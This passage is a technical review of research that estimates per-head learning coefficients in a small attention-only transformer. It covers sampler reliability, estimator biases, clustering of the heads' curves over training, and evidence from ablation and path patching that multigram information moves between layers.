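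The benchmark's settings also differ greatly from those of the head-by-head study, as the table above shows, so its results are weak evidence about errors at nβ = 30 and γ = 200. In deep linear networks, the coefficient always equals half the number of independent directions that leave the set of optimal parameters. In general this number is only an upper limit on the coefficient, so other networks can be degenerate in ways the benchmark doesn't include.

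To see whether the comparison carries over to language models, Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the coefficient of single heads in a four-layer attention-only transformer. The true values are unknown there, so they checked whether the estimates were consistent across step sizes. For the head whose results they present, RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over training at step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly, while SGLD, which Wang and colleagues used, could return a plausible but wrong value.

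No theorem explains why any of these samplers should work on deep linear networks. Standard convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, typically a linear rate. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly whenever there are two or more layers. Some results show that the version of SGLD with exact gradients diverges in such cases. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

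### Checkpoints on a slope, and noise in the loss

Cai calculates how far the estimate falls at a checkpoint that is not at a minimum. If the loss has slope g and no curvature, the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ, which is −4.5g² at Wang and colleagues' settings. If the loss also has curvature, a small slope can cancel the curvature's contribution to the estimate. For a direction with μ = 1, that contribution is 0.07, and a slope of about 0.13 is enough to cancel it.

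Cai found large effects of this kind in five small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. The usual estimate averaged about −3,160 after the first pass through the data and became positive only after the eighth.

A method Toru Imai proposed in 2019 estimates λ from the variance of the losses instead of their mean. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² also gives λ. Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance, so this method does not need the checkpoint's loss as a baseline.

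But in practice the losses come from small batches, and differences between batches add variance, which the factor (nβ)² magnifies. Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several independent batches at each draw, measures how much these values differ, and subtracts the variance due to noise. Cai proves that this gives the right variance on average for the settings the chain visited, but not that these were the right settings to visit.

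Cai tested the correction on two losses, u² and u²v², whose true coefficients are both 1/2. Noise raised the uncorrected estimates to 6.8 and 6.7. The corrected estimates were 0.58 and 0.43, close to the 0.55 and 0.42 that theory predicts at the finite temperature used.

In the digit classifiers, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes through the data. Between then and the hundredth pass, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks while the corrected one rose. Noise can therefore reverse the apparent direction of change, which matters for any method that interprets the shape of a curve. Wang and colleagues' estimator averages the losses, so batch noise largely cancels out and this particular bias does not affect it.

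The variance method does not solve the problem of slopes. For a pure slope it gives +(nβ)²g²/γ, an error of the same size with the opposite sign. Cai's corrected curve also lost its late rise when a further adjustment removed the linear part of the loss changes, so the rise may not reflect curvature. Cai tested only one small architecture and did not apply the method to attention heads.

### Rounding the weights of larger models

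For language models with billions of weights, Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent quantity that should change with the coefficient. They used the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints, in sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. At each checkpoint they rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. A lower coefficient should allow coarser rounding. They predict from a rough argument that the number of bits needed per weight is about (λ/d) · log₂(1/t), where d is the number of weights and t is the tolerated loss increase.

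They found that checkpoints with higher estimated coefficients needed finer rounding. The relation was close to linear over a large part of training (R² of about 0.98), though the fits leave out some checkpoints. The paper states this linear relation for the number of values in one place and for the number of bits, the logarithm of that number, in another.

This is good evidence that the estimates for large models are not just an artefact of sampling, but it is weaker than the R² suggests. Both quantities rise throughout training, and two steadily rising curves often correlate strongly. Rounding and sampling also both disturb all the weights by small amounts. To second order, random rounding errors raise the loss in proportion to the sum of the curvatures, and for shallow directions the soft count is also roughly proportional to that sum. The two quantities could therefore agree because both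 are sensitive to steepness, whether or not either one measures the volume exponent. Urdshals and colleagues name the sensitivity to settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values as their main limitations.

### Absolute values and rankings

These checks do not justify reading a head's estimate as an absolute coefficient. An estimate of 10 does not mean the head has 20 effective weights, since a different tether or temperature would give a different number. Evidence from Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, also suggests that SGLD draws leave the region where the model's predictions stay the same.

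Wang and colleagues claim only that the order of the heads is right. This is more plausible, but the formula for the quadratic case shows that the order can still be wrong. Suppose that head A has 100 directions with curvature 1, head B has 20 directions with curvature 100, and all their other directions are flat. The true coefficients are 50 for A and 10 for B, but at nβ = 30 and γ = 200, exact sampling reverses the order, giving 6.5 for A and 9.4 for B.

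The order is reliable in this sense when the heads being compared have similar mixtures of steep and shallow directions. Otherwise, estimates made at identical settings still rank heads by how much the loss rises when their weights move by a typical amount. This isn't a ranking of the exact coefficients, but it can be useful even if those are all equal, as they could be under the theorem of Ji and colleagues.

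### Cost

Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as a training step on a batch of the same size, because the gradient has to pass through the network even when only one head's weights change. Four chains of 200 draws make 800 steps per head at each checkpoint, or 12,800 for the sixteen heads of the two-layer model. Measuring all the heads at four checkpoints takes about as many steps as the 50,000-step training run. Each additional kind of text requires another full set of estimates.

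Hitchcock and Hoogland report that training their four-layer model took about an hour on a TPUv4, one of Google's AI chips, and that estimating one head's coefficient over the course of training took about 15 minutes. At that rate, all 32 heads would take about eight hours with one sampler and one step size.

Wang and colleagues say that ablation generally takes less compute than estimating the coefficient, and that estimating the Hessian's trace takes about as much. But the coefficient estimates needed careful tuning, while the trace estimates hardly depended on their settings. Tuning means repeating the coefficient estimates with several step sizes, temperatures and tether strengths before the main run.

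## Head-by-head curves over training

Wang and colleagues wanted to find which parts of the network were responsible for changes such as the fall in stage LM3. They estimated a weight-refined coefficient for each of the sixteen heads at checkpoints throughout training and plotted each head's coefficient as a curve. They then asked whether heads that do similar work have similar curves.

Layer and head numbers start from zero, so head 0:5 is the sixth head of the first layer and head 1:7 is the last head of the second layer.

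### Sixteen curves

The curves look alike early in training, then diverge. Heads of the same type end up with curves of similar height and shape that change direction at similar steps. The highest estimates are about 70 in the first layer and about 50 in the second, and most heads end training between 20 and 50. Wang and colleagues say that they could not have grouped the heads from their final values alone, without seeing how the curves developed.

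The final estimates for the sixteen heads add up to at least about 300, while the estimate for the whole model is below about 180. The sum is larger because heads share constraints, so a change in one head's curve is not a share of the change in the whole-model estimate.

### Sorting the heads by what they do

To check the curves against something independent, Wang and colleagues had to assign each head a type without using the coefficient. They replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much the loss rose on each token in 100,000 samples of training text. They kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest rise. A full sample has 1,024 tokens, so these are roughly the worst-hit one in 100,000. For each of them they looked at the surrounding text and at the token to which the head attended most, and tried four patterns in order:

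1. **Induction.** The token continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text, and the head attends to the position where a previous-token head or an induction head should attend.
2. **Brackets.** The token closes something that an earlier token opened, and everything in between is properly nested. This includes quotation marks and pairs of words such as "neither … nor" or "Why … ?".
3. **Skip n-grams.** The token completes a phrase with a gap in it, such as "prevent … from". The researchers matched tokens against a list that they had drawn up partly by reading examples.
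4. **n-grams.** The sequence from the most-attended token up to the predicted one occurs at least twice among the remaining tokens.

Each token counts toward the first pattern it fits. The head takes its label from the pattern with the most tokens, even if that pattern covers only 30% of them and another 40% fit no pattern. Wang and colleagues began by identifying the previous-token and induction heads, the same four heads that Hoogland and colleagues had found from their attention patterns, and classified the current-token head separately.

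| Type | Heads | Examples of predictions that suffer most |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Repeated names, repeated dates |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Several n-grams; role not fully understood |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Repeated sequences |
| Multigram, mainly brackets | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Closing brackets and quotation marks, "neither … nor" |
| Multigram, other | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | "Chamber of Commerce", "Associated Press", prices |

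Some of these labels have much better support than others. Bracket patterns account for 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. For 0:7, the label depends on the researchers' reading of examples that the automatic test missed. The n-gram test accepts a sequence of any length, with any degree of attention, as long as the sequence recurs once. With some manual inspection, the four patterns cover almost every token by the end of training, but this is not very informative because the n-gram test is so loose.

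The labels also describe the heads only at the end of training. At step 8,500, near the end of LM3, the two previous-token heads were still completing simple n-grams. Head 0:0 was spreading its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, which may be why its curve differs from those of the other multigram heads during the first three stages.

### Memorized multigrams and the final value

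Wang and colleagues also counted how many different multigrams each head handles by adding up the distinct bracket pairs, skip n-grams and n-grams among the head's 1,000 tokens. The highest total was about 160. Among the multigram heads, those with higher counts tend to have higher final coefficients, with an r² of 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second. In the second layer, the heads with low values are the induction heads and the bracket heads.

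They take this as a sign that the coefficient follows the description length of what a head does. One sentence is enough to state the induction rule, and a short list covers the kinds of brackets. Describing a head that completes 150 unrelated phrases takes a list of 150 entries.

The correlations are based on only five multigram heads in the first layer and six in the second. With so few points, an r² this high would arise by chance about 5% of the time in the first layer and 1.5% in the second. The count also measures variety among the predictions a head affects most, which may differ from the number of multigrams it has stored. For example, a head that helps a little with thousands of phrases could get a low count.

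Reading the values as bits is also a problem, because the coefficient counts bits only for small increases in loss, and the increases here are large. By the estimator's formula with nβ = 30, an estimate of 20 means that the random changes to the head raised the loss by 0.67 on average, and an estimate of 50 means a rise of 1.67. Both are larger than the 0.40 by which the whole model's loss fell during LM4.

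The results fit at least as well with a more modest reading, in which the estimates rank heads by their sensitivity to disturbance. Memorizing many multigrams would make a head more sensitive, because more predictions would depend on its exact weights, but so would being useful for any other reason. The order of the heads by final estimate is close to their order by how much damage one form of ablation does.

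### What rising and falling curves mean

Wang and colleagues interpret a rise in a head's coefficient as an increase in the information its weights hold, which could include memorized text, and a fall as a decrease. They describe periods of rapid specialization, when the curves rise, followed by periods of refinement, when they fall.

Wang and colleagues compare this with the development of the brain, which first grows too many connections between neurons and later prunes many of them. Earlier work on image-recognition networks found a similar sequence: the information in the weights rose and then fell, and interfering with the training data during the rise did the most lasting damage. Wang and colleagues report no such experiment on attention heads, so the comparison is only an analogy for now.

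When a head's curve falls, Wang and colleagues prefer not to say that the head is "forgetting" what it had "memorized", because the precise meaning of these words is unclear, although they do write elsewhere that some first-layer heads begin "forgetting" simple multigrams. They point instead to a theorem that uses a related measure of information in the weights to limit how much a network's internal activity can reveal about its input. Nobody has yet extended the theorem to the learning coefficient, but if the same result held, a fall in the coefficient would be consistent with the network discarding details of the input that it does not need.

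A head's curve can fall without any change in the head. Its coefficient can fall if a second head learns to do the same job, as in the example with output a + b − ab. It also falls if later layers come to depend less on the head's output. Part of a fall may only mean that training is still moving the head's weights towards a better setting, because a slope in the loss lowers the estimate.

In small transformers that learn to sort lists of numbers, the learning coefficient can fall for different reasons. A one-head model can reach perfect accuracy by about step 100. Around step 1,000, its whole-model coefficient falls while its accuracy stays the same, and the matrices inside the head become simpler. Since this model has only one head, a fall does not require division of labour between heads. In a two-head model, the coefficient starts to fall at about the same step, and the heads then divide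 the range of numbers between them. The two heads overlap most when the coefficient is at its peak. Wang and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which specialization accompanies a rising coefficient.

### Whether the curves sort the heads by type

Wang and colleagues say that grouping the heads by their curves gives the same groups as sorting them by type. They tested this with four clustering algorithms, which group curves by similarity without any information about what the heads do.

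- **Euclidean K-means** starts with a chosen number of centre curves, assigns each head to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. It measures distance step by step, so the height of a curve matters a great deal.
- **K-means with time warping** can stretch or compress the time axis to line up two curves before comparing them.
- **Hierarchical clustering** starts with every head in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least spread.
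- **Shape-based K-means** ignores differences in height and scale.

The table shows the groups when the heads are divided into three groups in the first layer and two in the second. With these numbers, the groups could match the types perfectly.

| Algorithm | First layer, three groups | Second layer, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean K-means | 0:1 and 0:4; 0:5; the rest | 1:6 and 1:7; the rest |
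| K-means with time warping | 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5; 0:6 and 0:7; the rest | 1:3, 1:5, 1:6 and 1:7; the rest |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5; 0:6 and 0:7; the rest | 1:6 and 1:7; the rest |
| Shape-based K-means | 0:1 and 0:4; 0:5; the rest | 1:6 and 1:7; the rest |

Two of the four algorithms reproduce the types exactly in the first layer, and three do so in the second. The other results still make some sense. For example, time warping groups the two second-layer bracket heads with the induction heads, and both kinds follow fairly simple rules. When set to produce four groups in the second layer, three of the algorithms put the two bracket heads in their own group and split the remaining four multigram heads into two pairs. Wang and colleagues found no obvious difference in what those four heads do that would explain the split.

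Euclidean and shape-based K-means give the same groups, even though only the Euclidean version is sensitive to the height of the curves. The types of heads must therefore differ in the shape of their curves as well as in height.

Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the curves, of which there are only eight per layer. They also calculated three standard scores for clustering quality. For Euclidean K-means, the silhouette score is best with two groups in both layers, the Davies–Bouldin index with five in both, and the Calinski–Harabasz index with four in the first layer and five in the second. No score is best with three groups in the first layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scores did not work well here, probably because there are so few curves and because the scores measure distance when shape seems to matter more. They recommend a majority vote among the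 algorithms, with extra weight for the shape-based one.

The match with the types is still unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 168 ways to divide eight heads into groups of five, two and one, and 28 ways to pick two heads out of eight. Choosing the number of groups by eye makes a chance match more likely than these counts imply, but not likely enough to explain agreement in both layers.

Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on training text to its curve on computer code, then clustered the joined curves. The induction heads stand out on code, which may have helped the algorithms separate them, but the shape-based algorithm worked best without the curves on code.

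### Three more training runs

Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way from different random starts. They took the groups that the shape-based algorithm had found in the original run and assigned each new head to the group that its curve matched best. This is a stronger test than clustering each run afresh, because the groups were already fixed.

The groups mostly carried over to the new runs. Each run has one current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, and the rest appear to be multigram heads. Which head has a given role varies between runs. The induction head is 1:0 in the second run and 1:6 in the third, while the fourth run has two, 1:1 and 1:3.

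There were two reported exceptions. In the second run, the method assigned a previous-token head to the current-token group. In the third, no clustering separated the current-token head from the others. The current-token type was the hardest to recognize, probably because each run has only one such head, so the original group consisted of a single curve.

Two of the four runs, including the original, have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two have one of each. Some runs have no LM3 stage, because the whole model's coefficient never falls. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their runs, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

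But in every run, the multigram heads' coefficients start to fall after LM2, whether or not the total does. This is the best available explanation for the total's fall in LM3. In the runs where the total doesn't fall, other changes evidently offset the heads' decline.

### What the curves locate

In these results, "where" means which head's curve bends and "when" means the training step at which it bends, though both are less precise than they sound.

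A change in one head can bend another head's curve, so a bend means only that the relation between the second head and the loss has changed. Checking whether that head's own computation has changed requires examining the head directly, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared the tokens most affected by ablation at step 8,500 with those most affected at the end of training.

The step at which a curve changes depends partly on the estimator's settings. On several kinds of text, Wang and colleagues found that the whole-model coefficient fell between steps 5,500 and 8,000, instead of 6,500 and 8,500. They think this is likely because they had raised nβ from 23 to 30. A difference of 1,000 steps between two curves is therefore meaningful only if both were estimated with the same settings.

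### Why heads would start alike and then diverge

Recent theory gives a reason for the order in which this happens. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a much simpler network that they can describe exactly when the length D of its vectors is large. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal, and the network has to return that vector. The network has a single layer of heads, each with one weight vector, and averages their outputs.

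In their main example, the signal has two parts. One always points in the same direction, while the other flips its sign at random from one sequence to the next. The heads start as random vectors almost unrelated to either part. Training pushes them all towards the average signal, which is the constant part, and they align with it after a short time that doesn't depend on D.

The flipping part averages to zero, so at first it does not push the heads in a shared direction. A head can learn it only by amplifying its slight initial leaning. These leanings are of size 1/√D and take time proportional to log D to become noticeable, after which the heads move apart. In a simulation with two heads and D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant part at about time 1 and separated only at about time 10. The proof assumes that the average signal and the initial weights are small, but simulations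 show the same two phases when they are larger.

If the signal has several parts of different strengths, the heads pick them up one after another. This matches the order Wang and colleagues saw, with similar curves at first and specialized ones later. In the language model, induction heads also depend on previous-token heads, which is a further reason for the order that cannot apply to a one-layer network. The theory does not calculate a learning coefficient, so it supports the order of events but does not explain the height or direction of any curve.

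In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study how much data heads need to specialize, rather than how much training time. They trained small versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on fixed datasets of different sizes. Heads that attend along grammatical relations, such as from a verb to its object, appeared abruptly once the dataset was large enough. They also derive a critical ratio of training sequences to D for the simplified network of Sagitova and colleagues, at which heads begin to align with different parts of the signal. The derivation relies on an assumption from statistical physics that nobody has proved for this case, but the result agrees with their simulations.

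With too little data and weak regularization (a penalty on large weights), the heads in this network also diverge, but only because each fits accidental features of the training set. Diverging curves alone therefore do not show that heads have learned different useful functions. For the two-layer model, that conclusion depends on the separate evidence from ablated tokens.

The two-layer model is also trained on new text at every step, so training time and the amount of data grow together. Its curves cannot show whether a head specialized at step 8,500 because it had received enough updates or because the model had been trained on enough examples. Separating the two would require training several models on fixed datasets of different sizes, as Catteau and colleagues did, and estimating the coefficient of each head in each model.

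## Changing the data: induction heads and the multigram circuit

Curves estimated on the training text distinguish types of heads, but they do not identify the patterns that each head handles. To find these patterns, Wang and colleagues estimated the heads' coefficients again on other data. They compared ordinary text with computer code and found a difference between the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. Using a smaller language model's predictions as the data led them to a group of heads in both layers that complete some multigrams together.

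### Why code

The researchers measured the learning coefficient of the whole model, with all its weights free to vary, on general text collections, abstracts of scientific papers sorted by field, web pages in other languages, and programs. On almost all of these, the curve over training looked like the curve on the training text shifted up or down. Among the abstracts, mathematics gave the highest curve, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Because their shape barely changes, these curves add little information about when the parts of a network change.

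On code from GitHub, the curve had a different shape, and the formation of the induction heads stood out much more than on ordinary text. Code suits induction because programs repeat the same variable names and pieces of syntax many times.

Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that a multigram head that completes phrases such as "Associated Press", which hardly ever occur in code, would have a lower coefficient on code than on the training text. They also correctly predicted that an induction head would have a higher coefficient on code.

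Only the first prediction is consistent with interpreting the coefficient as a measure of information. When the weights are at a minimum of the loss, the exact coefficient cannot be higher on code than on the training text, so the rise in the induction heads' estimates must have another cause, most likely the steepness of the loss.

The estimates increase with steepness. Suppose one direction in an induction head's weights matters only for repeated sequences, and its curvature is 2 on the training text and 4 on code because code has twice as many repeated sequences. At the study's sampling settings, this direction adds 0.12 to the estimate on the training text and 0.19 on code, although its true coefficient is one half on both. The rise is therefore good evidence that predictions on code depend more heavily on the induction heads, but poor evidence that these heads hold more information about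 code than about everything else.

If the trained weights are not at a minimum of the loss on code, the slope of the loss there lowers the estimates. That could explain some of the fall in the estimates for the multigram heads, but not the rise for the induction heads.

### Two induction heads that differ

At the end of training, the two induction heads have almost identical coefficients on the training text, but on code 1:6 has a significantly higher coefficient than 1:7. Unlike the rise itself, this gap was surprising, because both heads follow the same rule. Wang and colleagues predicted from the gap that 1:6 had specialized further, in the repeated patterns common in code.

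To check this, the researchers ablated each head and read the training passages where the loss rose most. The repeated sequences for 1:6 tended to contain punctuation and special characters, and they looked more like syntax or layout than those for 1:7, so the researchers list 1:6 as an induction head for code.

This check is independent of the estimates on code, because it uses ordinary training text and a different kind of disturbance. But it relies on reading examples, and the paper doesn't report how many of each head's passages are of this kind. A more direct test would be to ablate each head on code and on prose and compare the four increases in loss. If 1:6 has specialized in code, ablating it should raise the loss relatively more on code.

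The later paper *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives weak further evidence for this. It studied the same model with a related measure, the susceptibility, which is the rate at which a head's expected loss under sampling changes when the data shift slightly. On repeated sequences in patent documents, the second-layer multigram heads responded as though they worked against the repetition, and 1:6 shifted less in the same direction. The paper reports no such shift for 1:7. Patent documents are mostly prose, so the result fits the idea that 1:6 contributes more to repetition in code than in prose, though the study was not designed to test this.

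### When each induction head formed

The curves on code also differ in timing. The curve for 1:6 bends and peaks several thousand steps after the curve for 1:7, which is a large gap given that stage LM4, in which the model acquires induction, lasts only 8,500 steps. A score for the whole model would show one gradual improvement, even though the two heads formed one after the other.

Wang and colleagues also dated the formation of each head using the in-context learning score from Olsson and colleagues. This score is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th. For example, average losses of 3.2 at the 500th token and 3.6 at the 50th give a score of −0.4. The score falls as a model gets better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads are one of the main reasons it falls.

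They then computed the score over training with one of the two induction heads ablated. With 1:7 ablated, any fall in the score due to induction must come from 1:6, so the time of the fall shows when 1:6 formed. This fall coincided with the peak in the curve for 1:6 on code. When they ablated 1:6, the fall coincided with the peak for 1:7. They also estimated a single coefficient for the weights of both heads together. On code, it peaked when the ordinary score, with neither head ablated, stopped falling.

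This is some of the best evidence in the study that a feature of a curve marks a real event, because each of the three peaks matches a change in behaviour that the researchers measured without using the coefficient. It also gives the peaks a meaning, since a head's coefficient on code peaks at about the time its contribution to in-context learning has appeared.

The evidence comes from two heads in one training run. Of the other three runs, only the fourth has two induction heads and would allow a repeat. The in-context learning score also counts any improvement in prediction from earlier text, such as predicting the close of a bracket that opened long before, so it does not isolate induction. The match in timing does not explain why the coefficient should fall after a head has formed.

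### A one-layer model as the source of data

The second investigation began with the question of which multigrams need more than one head. A transformer can predict the second token of a bigram without attention heads, using only the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. A single head can complete a three-token pattern with a gap in it. More complex multigrams may require heads in different layers to combine, as the previous-token and induction heads do.

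Early in training, the two-layer model makes predictions much like those of a transformer with no attention layers, and then like those of a one-layer transformer. Its behaviour starts to differ from that of the one-layer model around stage LM3, between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Since a one-layer model cannot combine heads in sequence, Wang and colleagues looked for coordination between layers from that stage on. They also suspected that heads would have to give up some of the simpler multigrams they had already stored.

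Testing this required data that contained the simpler multigrams but no more complex patterns, whereas ordinary text always contains both. A trained one-layer transformer has learned only patterns that attention heads can capture without help from an earlier layer, so its predictions can serve as a simplified version of the language. The researchers trained such a model in the same way as the two-layer one and used it as the source of the data.

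The literal way to do this would be to generate text with the one-layer model. To save computation, they kept ordinary text and replaced only the target of the prediction. Where the usual loss compares the two-layer model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, the new loss compares them with the probabilities that the one-layer model gives at the same position:

ℓ(w; M) = average over texts and positions x of KL( M(· | x) ‖ p(· | x; w) )

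M is the fixed one-layer model, p is the two-layer model with weights w, and KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ji and colleagues use a similar formula, but they compare a network with its own unperturbed predictions, so every checkpoint is a minimum. Here the reference is another network, so a checkpoint is near a minimum only if the two models nearly agree.

The curves from this loss are similar to those from the ordinary loss early in training, when the two-layer model still behaves much like a smaller one. From around LM3 onward, the coefficients measured against the one-layer model decrease relative to the ordinary ones in all the heads. The researchers interpret this as a relative loss of information about simple multigrams.

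During LM3, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads begin to fall, while those of the second-layer heads are still rising. The second-layer coefficients don't start to fall until LM5, and they fall much less.

The previous-token, current-token and induction heads were among those with the largest relative decrease. This was easy to explain, because they were completing simple multigrams at step 8,500 and did something else by the end of training. Surprisingly, the first-layer multigram heads were also in this group. Ablation indicated that they worked mainly on multigrams throughout training, so there was no obvious reason for them to lose information about multigrams.

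### How the search went

In the podcast interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland, who worked on the study, described the search to Filan. The paper presents the one-layer comparison as the test of a hypothesis, while his account starts with the curves. After the second stage, the coefficient measured against the one-layer model peaked and then fell in the first layer, but kept rising in the second. It looked as if information about multigrams was moving from the first layer to the second.

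The team then found a handful of multigrams that had moved. They noticed that heads in different layers had come to affect the same tokens, and they used further ablations and comparisons of the heads' weights to test whether information passed between them. According to Hoogland, a sign of migration can prompt such an investigation, but the other tools have to confirm the result. He also told Filan that the researchers still do not fully understand the model.

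The curves suited this limited role because a fall against the one-layer model can have more than one cause. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" the one-layer model gives "sat" a probability of 0.05 and the two-layer model gives it 0.5, and that both divide the rest among other tokens in the same proportions. The divergence is then 0.49. If a random change to an induction head's weights reduces the two-layer model's probability to 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.20. The change makes the model worse at predicting the text but brings it closer to the one-layer model. The estimate is the average increase in loss, which here is the divergence, so such cases lower the estimate.

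A head's curve can therefore fall either because its weights no longer hold simple multigrams or because the head has begun to contribute to predictions that a one-layer model cannot make. The first is the paper's interpretation. In the second case, the fall would not mean that the head held less information, but it would still mean that the head had become involved in something that needs two layers. The distinction made little difference when choosing which heads to examine next. The curve did not show what the first-layer heads had begun to do, or which later heads used their output.

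### Multigrams that moved between heads

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues ablated each head at step 8,500 and again at the end of training (step 50,000), and compared the tokens whose predictions worsened most.

| Prediction | Head affected at step 8,500 | Head affected at step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "ago" in "years ago", "one year ago" | 0:0 | 1:0 |
| "ago" as the end of a word, as in "Santiago" | 0:0 | 0:0 |
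| "an" after "more … th", to complete "than" | 0:7 | 1:1 |
| Pieces of "Fitzgerald", "transient", "transactions" | 0:7 | No longer among the tokens most affected for 0:7 |

The word "ago" is the clearest case. At step 8,500, head 0:0 predicts it at the end of time expressions, and head 1:0 has no visible role. By the end of training, 1:0 predicts "ago" in time expressions, and 0:0 predicts it only when it completes a longer word, such as "archipelago". This division makes sense because completing a word takes only the token or two before it. Head 1:0, which now handles time expressions, can use information the first layer has already added.

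Head 0:7 changes more thoroughly. At first it completes fragments of words and comparisons, but by the end it mainly affects closing brackets and quotation marks, which head 1:5 in the second layer also specializes in. Head 1:5 attends mostly to the opening bracket that the next token has to match, but 0:7 spreads its attention more widely. This difference suggested to the researchers that 0:7 had stopped completing multigrams by itself and now mainly passed information forward to heads such as 1:5.

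The comparison is limited because each list holds only the 1,000 tokens with the largest increase in loss. A multigram can drop off a head's list when other tokens overtake it, even if the head still contributes to predicting it. This is less of a concern for "ago", which left one head's list and appeared on another's.

The timing is also uncertain, because a multigram could have moved at any point between step 8,500 and the next comparison, 41,500 steps later. Step 8,500 falls at the end of LM3, when the first-layer curves had already begun to decline. Five heads store many multigrams each, so the fall in the curves does not depend on a few examples like these. The examples make migration credible but do not establish how much of the fall it accounts for.

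### Nested brackets

Matching brackets was a way to test whether the second layer depended on the first. In the text "(see the appendix", one head could find the bracket to close by attending to the most recent opening bracket. In "(see the appendix [page 4] for details", the most recent opening bracket is the square one, which is already closed, so the model has to match the round one. To do that, it needs some record of which brackets are still open.

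Two layers can supply such a record. Heads in the first layer could add to each position a measure of how many brackets are open there, and a head in the second layer could attend to the latest opening bracket at the current depth. A first-layer head with wide attention, like 0:7, could help with the counting. Wang and colleagues did not examine whether the heads follow this procedure. They mention that others have written an algorithm a transformer can use for nested brackets, and that it is unclear whether trained transformers learn anything like it.

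They did test whether the dependence exists, on artificial sentences with parentheses, some nested and some not. Ablating 1:5 altogether made the loss rise sharply, which confirmed that the head matters for closing brackets. To see how much of its work relies on the first layer, they used path patching, a method that disturbs a single route through a network:

1. They ran the model with the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and saved what 1:5 produced under these conditions.
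2. They ran the model again on the same text with everything intact, except that they replaced the output of 1:5 with the saved one.
3. They compared the loss in the second run with the loss of the undisturbed model.

In the second run, the first-layer heads still have all their other effects, on the final prediction and on the other second-layer heads, so any increase in loss must come from removing their contribution to 1:5.

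On nested brackets, the loss began to rise at about the time the researchers expected the first-layer heads to change roles. On unnested brackets, the loss also rose during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of LM5. So in the trained model, head 1:5 needs the first-layer multigram heads to close nested brackets but hardly needs them for unnested ones.

The simple brackets serve as a control. Replacing the outputs of several heads with averages gives head 1:5 inputs unlike any it receives in ordinary use, and that alone might have made it fail. If so, it should have failed on both simple and nested brackets. The control works well for the end of training but less well for LM4, when patching hurt performance on both. During that stage, 1:5 may have depended on the other heads for more than tracking nesting, or the unusual inputs may have caused part of the damage.

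Path patching is the strongest evidence in this investigation because it intervenes on one connection and measures the effect. But it does not confirm the hypothesis about 0:7, because the researchers ablated all five first-layer multigram heads together, and any of the other four might supply what 1:5 needs. Patching the five one at a time would settle this, unless two of them can substitute for each other.

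Baker and colleagues also found 0:7 grouped with the bracket heads. They looked for the main patterns in how the heads respond to individual tokens, and the third pattern involved closing brackets. Five heads had a positive weight in it, including 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5. Because they analysed each layer separately, the result shows that heads in both layers respond to brackets, but not that information passes between them. The pattern accounts for less than 1% of the variation in either layer, and they consider its match with brackets less clear than that between their second pattern and the induction heads.

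### Composition scores

The last check uses only the weights. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query, computed from the vector at the current position, with a key computed from the vector at each earlier position. A head in an earlier layer can change the keys by adding information to those vectors, which researchers call K-composition. Induction depends on K-composition because the induction head finds the right position using the information that the previous-token head added there.

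The K-composition score measures how far one head's output overlaps with what a later head reads when it computes its keys:

score = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖ )

W_OV determines what the earlier head adds for a given input, and W_QK determines the later head's attention. The bars stand for the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is zero if the later head's keys don't depend on anything the earlier head adds. With 256-dimensional vectors, two unrelated heads would score about 1/16, or 0.06.

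Scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and began to rise again during LM4. Each first-layer multigram head's scores with the second-layer multigram heads moved closely together. Meanwhile, the scores between multigram heads and induction heads started to decline, as if the network were separating into two groups, one for induction and one for multigrams. Wang and colleagues call the second group the multigram circuit.

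The current-token head, 0:5, behaves oddly. Its scores with the second-layer multigram heads rise steeply towards the end of LM4 and drop just as steeply early in LM5. The researchers cannot fully explain this head, so it may play a temporary part in the circuit or none.

These scores use no text or sampling, so the problems with estimating the coefficient cannot have produced them. Their timing also roughly matches that of the path patching results. But an overlap between what one head writes and what another reads does not show that the second head uses the information on any particular text. The scores are also not specific to brackets, since they rise for all the multigram heads together. When one first-layer head's scores with several later heads change together, the first-layer head has probably changed, with its output turning towards directions that the later heads already share.

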